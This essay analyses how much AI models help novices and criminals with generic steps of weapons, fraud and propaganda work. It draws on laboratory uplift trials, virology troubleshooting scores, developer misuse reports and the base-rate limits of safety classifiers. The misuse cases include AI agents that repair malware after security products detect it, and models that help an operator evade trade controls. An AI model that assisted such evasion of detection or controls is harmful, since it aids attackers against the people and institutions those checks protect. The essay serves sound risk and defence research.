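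Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that novices can't tell good guidance from bad, and that even perfect instructions have to be adapted to local conditions. She also thinks her opponents define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that an expert could write down if asked. She says some tacit knowledge is habits that people don't know they have, some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team splits up, and some lies in how an organisation works.

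Part of this dispute is about what "tacit knowledge" means. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" made explicit. Brent and McKelvey's argument is about knowledge that nobody has written down yet, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best points are about knowledge that perhaps cannot be written down. Harry Collins, who divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, also sets the latter apart.

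Her objection about errors has weakened, because models have improved a great deal since 2024 and a novice has fewer mistakes to catch. Her objection about hands-on skill and teams doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. But she also claims that replicating past work takes every kind of tacit knowledge, and that no individual can have them all. This seems too strong as a general rule about weapons, given what one man did in Norway.

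### What evidence would separate the two views

A harmless experiment could test much of this. Suppose three groups of novices try to brew beer in an unfamiliar brewery, from raw malt to sealed bottle. One group has the best written instructions, another also has a language model to consult, and the last has an experienced brewer beside them. If the group with the model did as well as the group with the brewer, then either the missing knowledge could be put into words or it didn't matter. If the group with the model kept failing at points where the written guidance was correct, the result would support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument.

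The experiment would have to cover the whole process, because a test of one stage can't reveal trouble in fitting the stages together. The researchers should also record where each attempt ended, since an overall success rate shows whether a barrier exists but not which step it is. Even then, a study lasting a few weeks would provide little evidence about knowledge that teams build up over years.

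Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls for observing working scientists who use AI to see what they can do with it, where they get stuck and how they recover. Such observations would be valuable, but they would reveal more about experts than about novices. Studies of actual weapons work face legal and safety limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still finds substantial uncertainty about how AI capabilities affect the real risk, partly because such studies are difficult and partly because of the material barriers to producing weapons. Laboratory trials with novices have begun to provide some of the missing evidence.

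Until there is more evidence, it seems reasonable to treat tacit knowledge as a serious obstacle to large programmes but not to rely on it to stop every individual. In both sides' best cases, success depended on trying again after a failure. The plant in Kazakhstan needed years of experiments to get its process working, and the Norwegian had to troubleshoot repeatedly.

### Why debugging is different

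The chain model allows one attempt at each step. If a person can repeat a step, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success p, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a step has a 20% chance of success, someone who tries five times has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Persistence can therefore make a hard step fairly easy, as long as each failure sets the person back little and they notice it.

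Debugging lets a person find the step that failed as well as try it again. In the earlier chain of six steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, a person who learns only at the end whether the whole thing worked has about a 7.6% chance of succeeding at least once in five complete runs. If the person can check each step before going on, and can try each one up to five times, the chance rises to about 83%. Both plans allow at most 30 attempts at individual steps, so nearly all the difference comes from knowing which step failed.

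Help with debugging can improve every step that the person can retry, including those specific to the dangerous task, whereas help with acquisition or scaling improves only one. Of the four operations, debugging is therefore the generic skill most likely to remove bottlenecks, although lawful projects need it just as much.

Avoiding detection allows a person to make more attempts. Someone who fails to notice a bad batch can start again next week, but someone who is arrested usually can't. If every failed attempt also carried a 10% chance of being caught, the 67% would fall to about 58%, and with a 50% chance it would fall to about 33%. Staying hidden therefore gives a person more chances to debug, and they need fewer of those chances if they debug well.

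Patience also limits how many attempts people make. Righetti estimates from past plots and a survey of forecasters that only about a third of people who spend a month trying to make a biological weapon would continue for three months, and about 8% for a year. The survey's median forecast was that a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of success in the laboratory after three months and 7% after a year. Most of the expected successes therefore came from the few people who would keep going. Righetti concludes that AI would have to help people succeed before they lose interest to raise the overall success rate much.

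### Where the independence assumptions fail

Both formulas assume independence, and real attempts violate it in ways that push the answers in opposite directions.

Some people are more capable than others, so multiplying average success rates makes a long task look harder than it is for the people best able to do it. Suppose half of those who try a six-step task have a 0.9 chance at every step and the other half have 0.1. The average at each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives a 1.6% chance of completing all six. In fact about 27% would complete them, almost all from the capable half. Righetti makes the same point about surgeons. One who has succeeded at ten operations is probably good, so the eleventh is more likely to succeed than the average would suggest.

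Treating repeated attempts as independent can overstate the chance of eventual success. With an independent 20% chance on each attempt, 67% of people would succeed within five attempts. If instead 20% of people always succeed at the step and 80% never do, the average chance per attempt is the same, but only 20% succeed after five attempts. A person who lacks a physical skill or has misunderstood the problem may fail in the same way every time. If people learn from each failure, their later attempts have better chances than the first, and assuming independence understates what persistence can do. A model that explains failures could help people who are stuck to learn from them, although it may not help those who lack the physical skill.

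The steps also affect one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that export controls force secret programmes to buy from several sources, whose products may not fit together. A programme could therefore succeed at acquisition in a way that lowers its chances at production. Listing a separate success rate for each step doesn't account for this integration problem.

Finally, a single chain of steps covers only one route. People who get stuck can switch to another method or another kind of attack, as Aum Shinrikyo did, so they are more likely to do some serious harm than to complete one particular plan.

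### From a capability test to a yearly risk

AI developers can measure whether a model answers questions about laboratory work or helps people do it, but they also need to know what the result means for the number of attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) pointed out that information is only part of what it takes to cause harm, and that researchers lacked detailed models of how access to information leads to it. A year later, Righetti offered a rough model of attempts by individuals, or groups of up to five, to cause an epidemic with a virus they have made.

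His model multiplies six factors. The first is the number of people with the education and money to try. The next three are the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who would also succeed outside the laboratory, and the share who would want to try in a given year. The last two are the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, meaning at least 10,000 deaths, and the average number of deaths if it does. The table gives his central estimates for the first four. A number after an arrow applies if AI passes two test thresholds.

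| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People with the means** | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| **Could do the laboratory work** | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| **Would also succeed outside it** | about 67% | about 30% | about 30% |
| **Would try in a year, per million** | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For every group, he puts the chance of an epidemic after a release at 20% and the average toll at 2.5 million deaths. One threshold is met if, in a trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who complete the laboratory work within three months by 10 percentage points. The other is met if, in a trial, AI helps graduates write operational plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory.

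Under these assumptions and without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records gave somewhat lower medians, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had first read a draft with his reasoning, which may have pulled their answers towards his. Several of their individual ranges didn't overlap.

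Multiplying the table's figures shows that biology PhDs account for roughly 70% of the risk at first, but only about a fifth once AI passes the thresholds. There are so many science graduates that even a modest success rate among them adds more risk than the experts do.

Much also depends on intent, which laboratory tests don't measure. Righetti assumes that twice as many non-experts would try if AI made success more likely. The table's figures give about 1.3% a year with that assumption (his simulation over ranges gives slightly less) and about 0.8% without it. The assumption is plausible, since al-Qaeda's deputy leader, according to Eden and colleagues, said the group had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. But Bajema and Zarka, who surveyed weapons experts about the effects of AI for *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), warn that greater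 capability doesn't automatically lead anyone to develop or use such weapons.

The experts Righetti interviewed did not think that a single technical step blocks every attempt. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that removing several does much more damage than removing one. His estimates show the same pattern. If only the graduates' laboratory success rises, even to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year because the other factors still limit the total. If one graduate in a million also wanted to try each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000.

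Many of those he interviewed also considered the laboratory work much harder than getting materials and avoiding detection. The table reflects this by giving graduates a 1% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and about a 30% chance of succeeding at the operational steps. By the 1/p rule, perfect help with the operational steps could multiply their overall chance of success by about three, while perfect help in the laboratory could multiply it by a hundred. However, the laboratory figure doesn't reflect only specific knowledge, because it includes troubleshooting.

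Righetti leaves the 30% unchanged even when AI gives good operational advice. He reasons that graduates who now succeed in the laboratory unaided are unusually able, and probably good at the work outside the laboratory too. With AI, less able people would also succeed in the laboratory, and they would need the operational advice just to match the unaided graduates outside it.

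## How much do AI models help with the generic steps?

Righetti's estimate of the yearly risk depends heavily on how much AI raises a novice's chances of success in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site set out to measure this, and Righetti was one of the researchers. The trial resembles the brewery experiment imagined in the previous section, except that none of the groups worked beside an experienced person.

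### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people recruited in the Boston area, who had at most two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques involved. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The participants first had four hours of training in how to use models. The team then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups then worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, in four-hour sessions.

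The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core workflow, a proxy for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set goals but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could retry as often as they liked.

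| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed the core workflow** | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| **Succeeded at cell culture** | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core workflow means very little because only nine people completed it. With one more success in the first group and one fewer in the second, the success rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%.

The cell culture results are more informative. If models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without) and met the threshold, though the people who kept attending may differ between the groups. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

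Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them, and behind only at the final step of cloning. These 21 results are weaker evidence than independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. Since so few people had finished the tasks, the team also pooled the data, and estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore the best guess, but no benefit is quite possible, and a tripling is unlikely.

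The team had expected more novices to succeed, planning for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results, including specialists in biosecurity and virology and forecasters with strong records. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts from this survey were 27% with models and 12% without. The forecasters therefore overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much models would help. Because completions were so rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

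The trial had a better chance of detecting a large effect. If models made success at each of the three core tasks 1.4 times as likely, and the tasks were independent, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely (1.4³). The trial had roughly a 73% chance of detecting an effect of that size and found no sign of one, which is mild evidence that the help was uneven across the tasks.

Righetti's threshold for laboratory work was a rise of 10 percentage points among science graduates over three months. Active Site's trial, which lasted two months and mostly involved undergraduates, found a fall of 1.4 points. The trial gives no reason to think that mid-2025 models had reached the threshold.

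### Where the novices got stuck

A natural explanation is that models can supply knowledge but not manual skill, and some of the trial's results fit this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys some things better than text, such as how healthy cells look and how to keep a culture free of contamination.

The results for the separate tasks fit that explanation less well. Cell culture takes careful handling and judgement by eye, yet models helped most clearly with this task. The researchers had expected it to be hard to learn without a teacher, but over half of the internet-only group managed it. In cloning, much of the trouble was with information. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they asked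 for the right ones about as often.

These requests are the trial's only evidence about acquisition, and they cover only the choice of materials because the laboratory supplied everything. They also fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that novices can't tell good guidance from bad. A novice who receives a wrong sequence is less likely than an expert to notice the error before ordering it.

Participants who used the models heavily did no better at cell culture than those who used them lightly, and 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to one. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access came to think the models less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that models would have helped. Hong and colleagues think that people more skilled at using models might have gained more, so the trial may understate what a novice with that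 skill could do.

### Larger gains on a computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, found much larger gains. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. They tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology on eight sets of problems that could be solved at a computer. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

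Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without, rather than 4.16 times, the study's headline figure. The range given with that figure (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, and the odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which correspond to an accuracy of 18%. Zhang and colleagues report an adjusted accuracy of just over 17% for novices with models, which is a large gain but still means they were wrong more than four times in five.

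They nevertheless did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. On many tests, a model working alone did better than a novice working with one. The novices sometimes overruled good answers or failed to ask for them, so a person who simply trusted the model would often have scored higher. In a laboratory, however, simply trusting the model would be a mistake if it recommended the wrong reagent.

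The gain disappeared on one long virus design task, where novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they gave every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, so nobody had to search for it. They didn't give the paper to the models. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models refused some requests, so this result is less reliable than the others. Their explanation is plausible, though, and would mean that a model adds much less for someone who already has the right document.

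Zhang and colleagues also used language models to label features of the written answers, to find out what had produced the gains. Access to models raised the share of answers with signs of major error correction by 37 percentage points, while the amount of independent research and explanation hardly changed. But only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help, while 35% named explanations of concepts. The labels suggest that much of the benefit came from debugging, but the 37-point estimate is very imprecise (its 95% range runs from 6 to 67 points), and some of the error correction attributed to novices may have been a chatbot checking its own work.

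People also have to notice an error before they can fix it. When novices said they were completely certain of an answer, those using models were right about 45% of the time, and those without models about 35%. Using models improved their judgement a little, but they were still badly overconfident.

### Why the two results differ

The studies set different kinds of task. Novices at a computer only had to give the right answer, while those in a laboratory then had to carry it out with living cells. The laboratory tasks also required many correct choices in a row, so one wrong reagent could spoil a week of work. Errors on the written questions didn't affect later questions.

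The internet also helped the groups without models more on some tasks than on others. Cell culture is a standard technique with plenty of videos, so people could already learn it well online. The written questions came from tests designed to be hard even for experts, and a search engine was little help with many of them. The long virus-design task supports this explanation, since the difference between the groups with and without models disappeared when everyone had a good source.

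The measured benefit of a model also depends on how many attempts people get. Suppose a model raises the chance of success on each independent attempt from 20% to 30%. With one attempt, people with the model succeed 1.5 times as often as those without it. With ten attempts, 97% of people with the model succeed (1 − 0.7¹⁰), compared with 89% of those without it (1 − 0.8¹⁰), which is only 1.1 times as often. The model helps equally on each attempt in both cases, but with ten attempts most of its benefit is time saved, because people need about 3.3 attempts on average to succeed instead of 5. The cell culture results fit this pattern, with a moderate difference in how many people succeeded and a clear difference in how soon. The core workflow results don't, since hardly anyone finished it.

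For someone planning harm, saving time can matter as much as a higher success rate, because it leaves less time to lose interest or be caught. A trial that pays novices by the hour and lets them fail safely can't measure how much saving time reduces either risk.

Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that models help novices find errors in written problems, but only indirect evidence about troubleshooting at the bench. There, a model has to rely on what the user describes or photographs, and the user may not know which detail matters. Neither study directly compared novices' success at diagnosing a failed experiment with and without a model, a test that would be worth running.

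### How troubleshooting scores have changed

The usual measure of how well models troubleshoot on paper is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio designed its 322 questions to test practical knowledge of virology, especially how to work out why an experiment failed. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists between four and ten statements. An answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model did better in early 2025 than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. That result was one reason Active Site ran its trial.

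| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| **Novices with the internet only** (2025) | 5% |
| **Experts, on average** | 22% |
| **Novices with models** (2025) | 28% |
| **GPT-5.5** (April 2026) | 52% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** (June 2026) | about 54% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** (September 2026) | 56% |

The novices' scores are from Zhang and colleagues, and the GPT-5.5 score is from SecureBio. The last two scores are from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They come from separate rounds of testing, so a difference of two points means little. OpenAI also reports a score of 63% for GPT-6 Astra when refusals count as correct, and treats this as an upper limit on the model's knowledge.

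The scoring method makes the gap between models and experts look wider than it is. Suppose every question had seven statements, and a person judged each one independently. Someone who judged 81% of statements correctly would get about 23% of the questions entirely right (0.81⁷), and someone who judged 92% correctly would get about 56% (0.92⁷). So cutting the error rate on statements from 19% to 8% could more than double the score. That is still a valuable improvement for a user who acts on every statement.

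GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on OpenAI's three other troubleshooting tests. In the first, the model has to explain how to fix a serious error introduced into a well-known published method. It scored 41%, below the 54% that OpenAI uses as the mark of a strong expert. The second uses methods that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not available online. The model scored 48%, above the corresponding mark of 36%. The third has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored 63%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct, against an expert mark of 80%.

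A written test of tacit knowledge can only contain what someone has put into words. OpenAI and its partners chose questions whose answers people would normally learn by trying a method or knowing someone who had. Collins would call most of this knowledge relational tacit knowledge. The test doesn't measure the bodily skill of handling cells, and a perfect score would not mean that a user had acquired it.

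Both novice studies used models from 2025, which are now far behind the best. On the test in the table, novices using those models scored half what GPT-6 Astra scores alone. Anthropic reports that its newer Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A repeat of either study would therefore probably find more uplift, and better models should make fewer mistakes such as wrong sequences and reagents. The size of the increase is harder to predict because the newer scores are for models answering alone. In 2025, models already outscored most experts on written tests, but hardly any of the novices who used them finished the workflow. OpenAI says that, as a precaution, it treats GPT-6 Astra as able to give novices meaningful help, and that further laboratory studies could change this conclusion.

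### What misusers ask models to do

The two novice studies provide little evidence about scaling, avoiding detection or obtaining materials. The main evidence on these steps comes from what developers publish about people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes six cases of work on conventional weapons, which in outline involve a lot of ordinary engineering and office work.

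One group in northern Yemen was developing guided rockets and missiles. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers, with one instance of the model writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They test-fired a rocket, and within hours of the test, which appears to have failed, they asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon.

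This is the clearest recorded example of someone using a model to debug a dangerous project. The report doesn't cover whether the group found the fault, so we can't tell if the debugging worked. The group also differed from the novices in the trials. According to Anthropic, the people in its weapons-building cases already had the hardware and expertise in using it. The model mostly gave them extra labour, which an uplift study of beginners isn't designed to measure. The group had also built simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude, so a ban would slow its work but might not end it.

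In another case, Claude helped with acquisition. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used it to look for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Claude did a purchasing clerk's work of finding suppliers, comparing prices, requesting quotes and drafting tender documents, partly for a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit. With some automation, it could process tenders of about 40 items each. Anthropic writes that such activity is hard to identify because the requests seem "individually mundane", but the manager's own briefings described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls.

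In a third case, a user whom Anthropic linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer used Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to protect ships against torpedoes. After each draft, the user had Claude criticise it as a hostile expert would, then revised the text to meet the objections. This is debugging applied to a document, as students do with their essays, and it probably saved the user several rounds of human review. Anthropic's biology cases also include clerical help, and the company judged that at least one of them involved little uplift.

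Computer intrusion seems different. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic describes, the models carried out or coordinated parts of the attack themselves, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one espionage campaign, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's tools and repaired those that had been detected, combining detection avoidance and debugging in a single automated process. The barrier that stopped most novices in the laboratory trial is also largely absent, since a model can act on a computer directly without a person doing the manual work. Uplift measured in biology may therefore be a poor guide to uplift in hacking, even for steps with the same name.

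### Routine work in fraud and propaganda

OpenAI's reports on misuse also describe much routine work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. For example, a scam network apparently in Cambodia tried to make its work "more efficient and error-free". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who had ChatGPT write messages that might be more engaging and sound less obviously non-native. Poor English used to be a small obstacle for fraudsters abroad, and models remove it almost completely.

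Some of this help is useful for several crimes. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that criminals in one Cambodian town used the model for romance fraud, fake investments and scams that impersonated the police. This fits the earlier finding that different frauds share steps, since the group could switch between frauds while using the same model for the writing. The case is not evidence that the same help would let them move from fraud to weapons.

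The most recent of the reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), concerns propaganda. One of its two cases is a Russian operation that targeted Latin America and ran a fake research centre. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. However, the operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents.

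A propaganda office needs progress reports for the same reason other organizations do, and if the model had refused to write them, this office would probably have lost some time and little else. But OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes a group of accounts that used AI to generate the product of an influence operation, social media comments and images, rather than its paperwork.

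OpenAI and Anthropic report similar kinds of routine work but differ on how important it is. OpenAI emphasizes that AI is one tool among several in operations that people largely run in traditional ways. Anthropic argues that, in cyber operations at least, AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between states and individuals. Both could be right, because a model can improve a single step of a scam by writing a better message, or take over many steps by running an intrusion. The companies also have different customers and published these reports at different times, when models had different abilities.

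### Misuse that developers don't see

All of these reports have a selection problem. Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and they publish the notable part of it. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they "aren't typical misuse".

An invented example shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model in a year. Of these, 100 make openly harmful requests, and 900 ask only for help that looks ordinary. If the developer detects 30% of the first group and 1% of the second, it finds 30 people who made open requests and 9 who did not. Open requests then account for 77% of known cases but only 10% of all cases. The developer could correct for this by dividing each count by its detection rate (30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 and 9 ÷ 0.01 = 900), but nobody knows those rates, because estimating them would require knowing about the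 misuse that went undetected.

The bias probably hides generic help more than specific help, since a request for a supplier's price list contains little that a classifier would flag. There is also an opposite bias, because investigators who have identified an account by other means can read its whole history and include ordinary requests in the published case that would never have raised an alarm. The mundane work in these reports may come mostly from people who also did something conspicuous. Anthropic linked nine accounts to one team building military drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work.

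Each company also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that people may use different models at different points in their work. If someone got the dangerous part from a textbook or another company's model and used ChatGPT only for the paperwork, OpenAI would see what looked like ordinary office work.

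Even a complete record of misuse would not measure uplift, because it has no comparison group. The purchasing manager in Moscow could presumably have hired a clerk instead, and the scammers were writing messages before they used a model to polish them. Anthropic tries to judge how much faster, wider or deeper an operation went because of AI, but it has to imagine how the operation would have gone without it. Anthropic also found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in these cases, apart from one illicit attempt to copy a model's abilities. That could mean the stronger safeguards on those models work, or that people who misuse them are better at making their use look ordinary.

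## Can a request for a generic step be recognised as dangerous?

Suppose our brewer asks a language model why a process that worked in a small pot keeps failing in a large tank. Someone planning harm could send the same question in the same words, so the two people can't be told apart from the question alone. Brewers, bakers and students who ask it far outnumber people with bad intentions.

### Why rare misuse produces so many false alarms

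Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged request is malicious:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a request is malicious before a detector has checked it, and the posterior odds are the odds after the detector has flagged it. The likelihood ratio is the share of malicious requests that the detector flags divided by the share of innocent requests that it flags.

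Suppose people send a model 10 million requests for help with generic steps, and 10 of these are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones would flag 9 malicious requests and about 100,000 innocent ones, a ratio of about 1 to 11,000.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests that also name a dangerous object is malicious. On these requests alone, the same detector gives posterior odds of 90 to 999, so about 8% of its flags are right. That is about 900 times better than before, entirely because malicious requests are less rare in this group. An 8% hit rate is still far too low to justify banning people, but it might be enough for deciding which requests to look at again.

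Computer security researchers met this problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small site that logs a million events a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 innocent event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be right. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be right. But if it caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 innocent event in 1,000, only about 2% would be right, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. He also warned that making a pattern more general, to catch more variations of an attack, increases the risk of false alarms. Replacing a rule against help with scaling up a particular weapon with a rule against help with "scaling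 up" is a very large generalisation of this kind.

Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) showed this with a hypothetical screening of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, using a test more accurate than the council thought the polygraph could be. If the threshold were set to catch 8 of the spies, the test would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. A threshold that cut that number to 39 would catch only 2 spies.

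The council also thought that the kind of question mattered. An investigator can ask whether a suspect saw the victim on Monday, and the answer is plainly true or false. Polygraph screening has to rely on generic questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, and even an honest employee may be unsure what counts. The council noted that doctors sometimes screen with imperfect tests, usually because a better test exists for people who test positive, but it knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph.

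### How accurate real detectors are

The prior odds depend on what counts as malicious. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that try to predict unethical behaviour by models, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real use. At that rate, if a detector correctly classified 90% of malicious queries and 90% of innocent ones, 44% of the queries it flagged would be malicious. But the 8% covers malicious queries of every kind, and requests that serve a serious attack must be far rarer.

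False positive rates can be much lower than the 1% in the invented example. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an early version of the company's safety classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and that a newer version refused 0.05% of them during a month of live traffic. The newer version runs a check that takes little compute on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger check, the kind of follow-up test the polygraph lacked. It also evaluates the model's answer together with the question. With a 0.05% false positive rate and the same 90% detection rate, the invented detector would flag about 5,000 innocent requests rather than 100,000. Where 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, about 64% of its flags would be right.

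Those classifiers mainly detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though, and most innocent users never ask for anything similar. Dangerous requests for a generic step are much harder to recognise, because malicious and innocent people may ask for the same thing. If both groups use the same words equally often, the likelihood ratio of those words is 1, and further training of the classifier can't raise it.

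A detector's measured accuracy also depends on which innocent cases it is tested on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One of them did well on a standard measure of accuracy, yet raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. It flagged 12% of ordinary innocent cases, but 39% of innocent cases chosen for being hard to tell from attacks. A false positive rate measured on everyday conversations may therefore greatly understate how often toxicologists or security testers are flagged, because their honest work resembles the harmful kind. Anthropic accepts some false positives on purpose by having its biology classifier block a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign.

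### Judging the action and the object separately

*ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, late 2026) tests how much is gained by looking at both the operation in a step and its object. It presents a system for language models connected to chemistry tools. The system sorts requests by whether they involve describing a compound, protecting people from it, transforming it or acquiring it. Separately, it checks the compound against official registries and estimates from its structure whether it resembles known dangerous compounds or would act on the body as they do.

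A fixed rule then combines the two judgements. The system allows requests to describe or protect, whatever the compound. The researchers call requests to transform or acquire "operational". The system intercepts these if the compound is flagged and holds them for review if the evidence is incomplete. The researchers tested the system on 82 risk compounds, which US regulators began controlling after 2016, and 410 ordinary reference compounds. Each compound appeared in the same 64 request templates, half of them operational.

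The system intercepted 93.9% of the operational requests about risk compounds and held the rest for review. It allowed 98.3% of the descriptive and protective requests. But it allowed only 74.9% of the operational requests about reference compounds, so it would have blocked or delayed about a quarter of such requests from a chemist doing lawful work with a harmless substance.

We can calculate how simpler rules would have performed from the published counts. In the table, "withheld" means intercepted or held for review. We generously assume that the action-only rule sorts every action correctly, while the compound-only rule uses the system's own flags and uncertainty about each compound.

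| What the rule considers | Operational requests about risk compounds withheld | All other requests withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Action alone** | 2,624 of 2,624 | 13,120 of 28,864 (45%) |
| **Compound alone** | 2,624 of 2,624 | 9,216 of 28,864 (32%) |
| **Both** | 2,624 of 2,624 | 3,565 of 28,864 (12%) |

All three rules stop the same dangerous requests, but they differ a lot in how much else they stop. A rule based on the action alone would block all help with making or buying any chemical. If the rule considered only the compound, it would block safety advice about the substances people most need to be careful with. A rule that considers both imposes about a quarter as many unnecessary restrictions as the action-only rule. This is good evidence, at least in chemistry, against judging a generic step without considering what it is applied to.

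The system wrongly withheld 269 descriptive requests, all from two templates. One asked for an explanation of the fields in an approval form for acquiring samples, and the other asked for edits to an existing text. Neither asked the model to help acquire or make anything, but both used the vocabulary of people who do so. Office work related to a sensitive activity is therefore easy to mistake for the activity itself. Of the 103 reference compounds delayed, 86 were waiting for checks on their identity or source, not because of suspicion. Better records could speed up these checks.

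General-purpose safety classifiers did much worse on chemistry. Shao and colleagues gave three of them requests about 13 risk compounds and 13 controls, in 16 versions. One classifier restricted 26% of the requests about risk compounds and 34% of those about controls. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.76, so a flag was weak evidence that the compound was harmless. The other two restricted few requests in either group. With so few compounds, these differences may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the classifiers could tell the groups apart.

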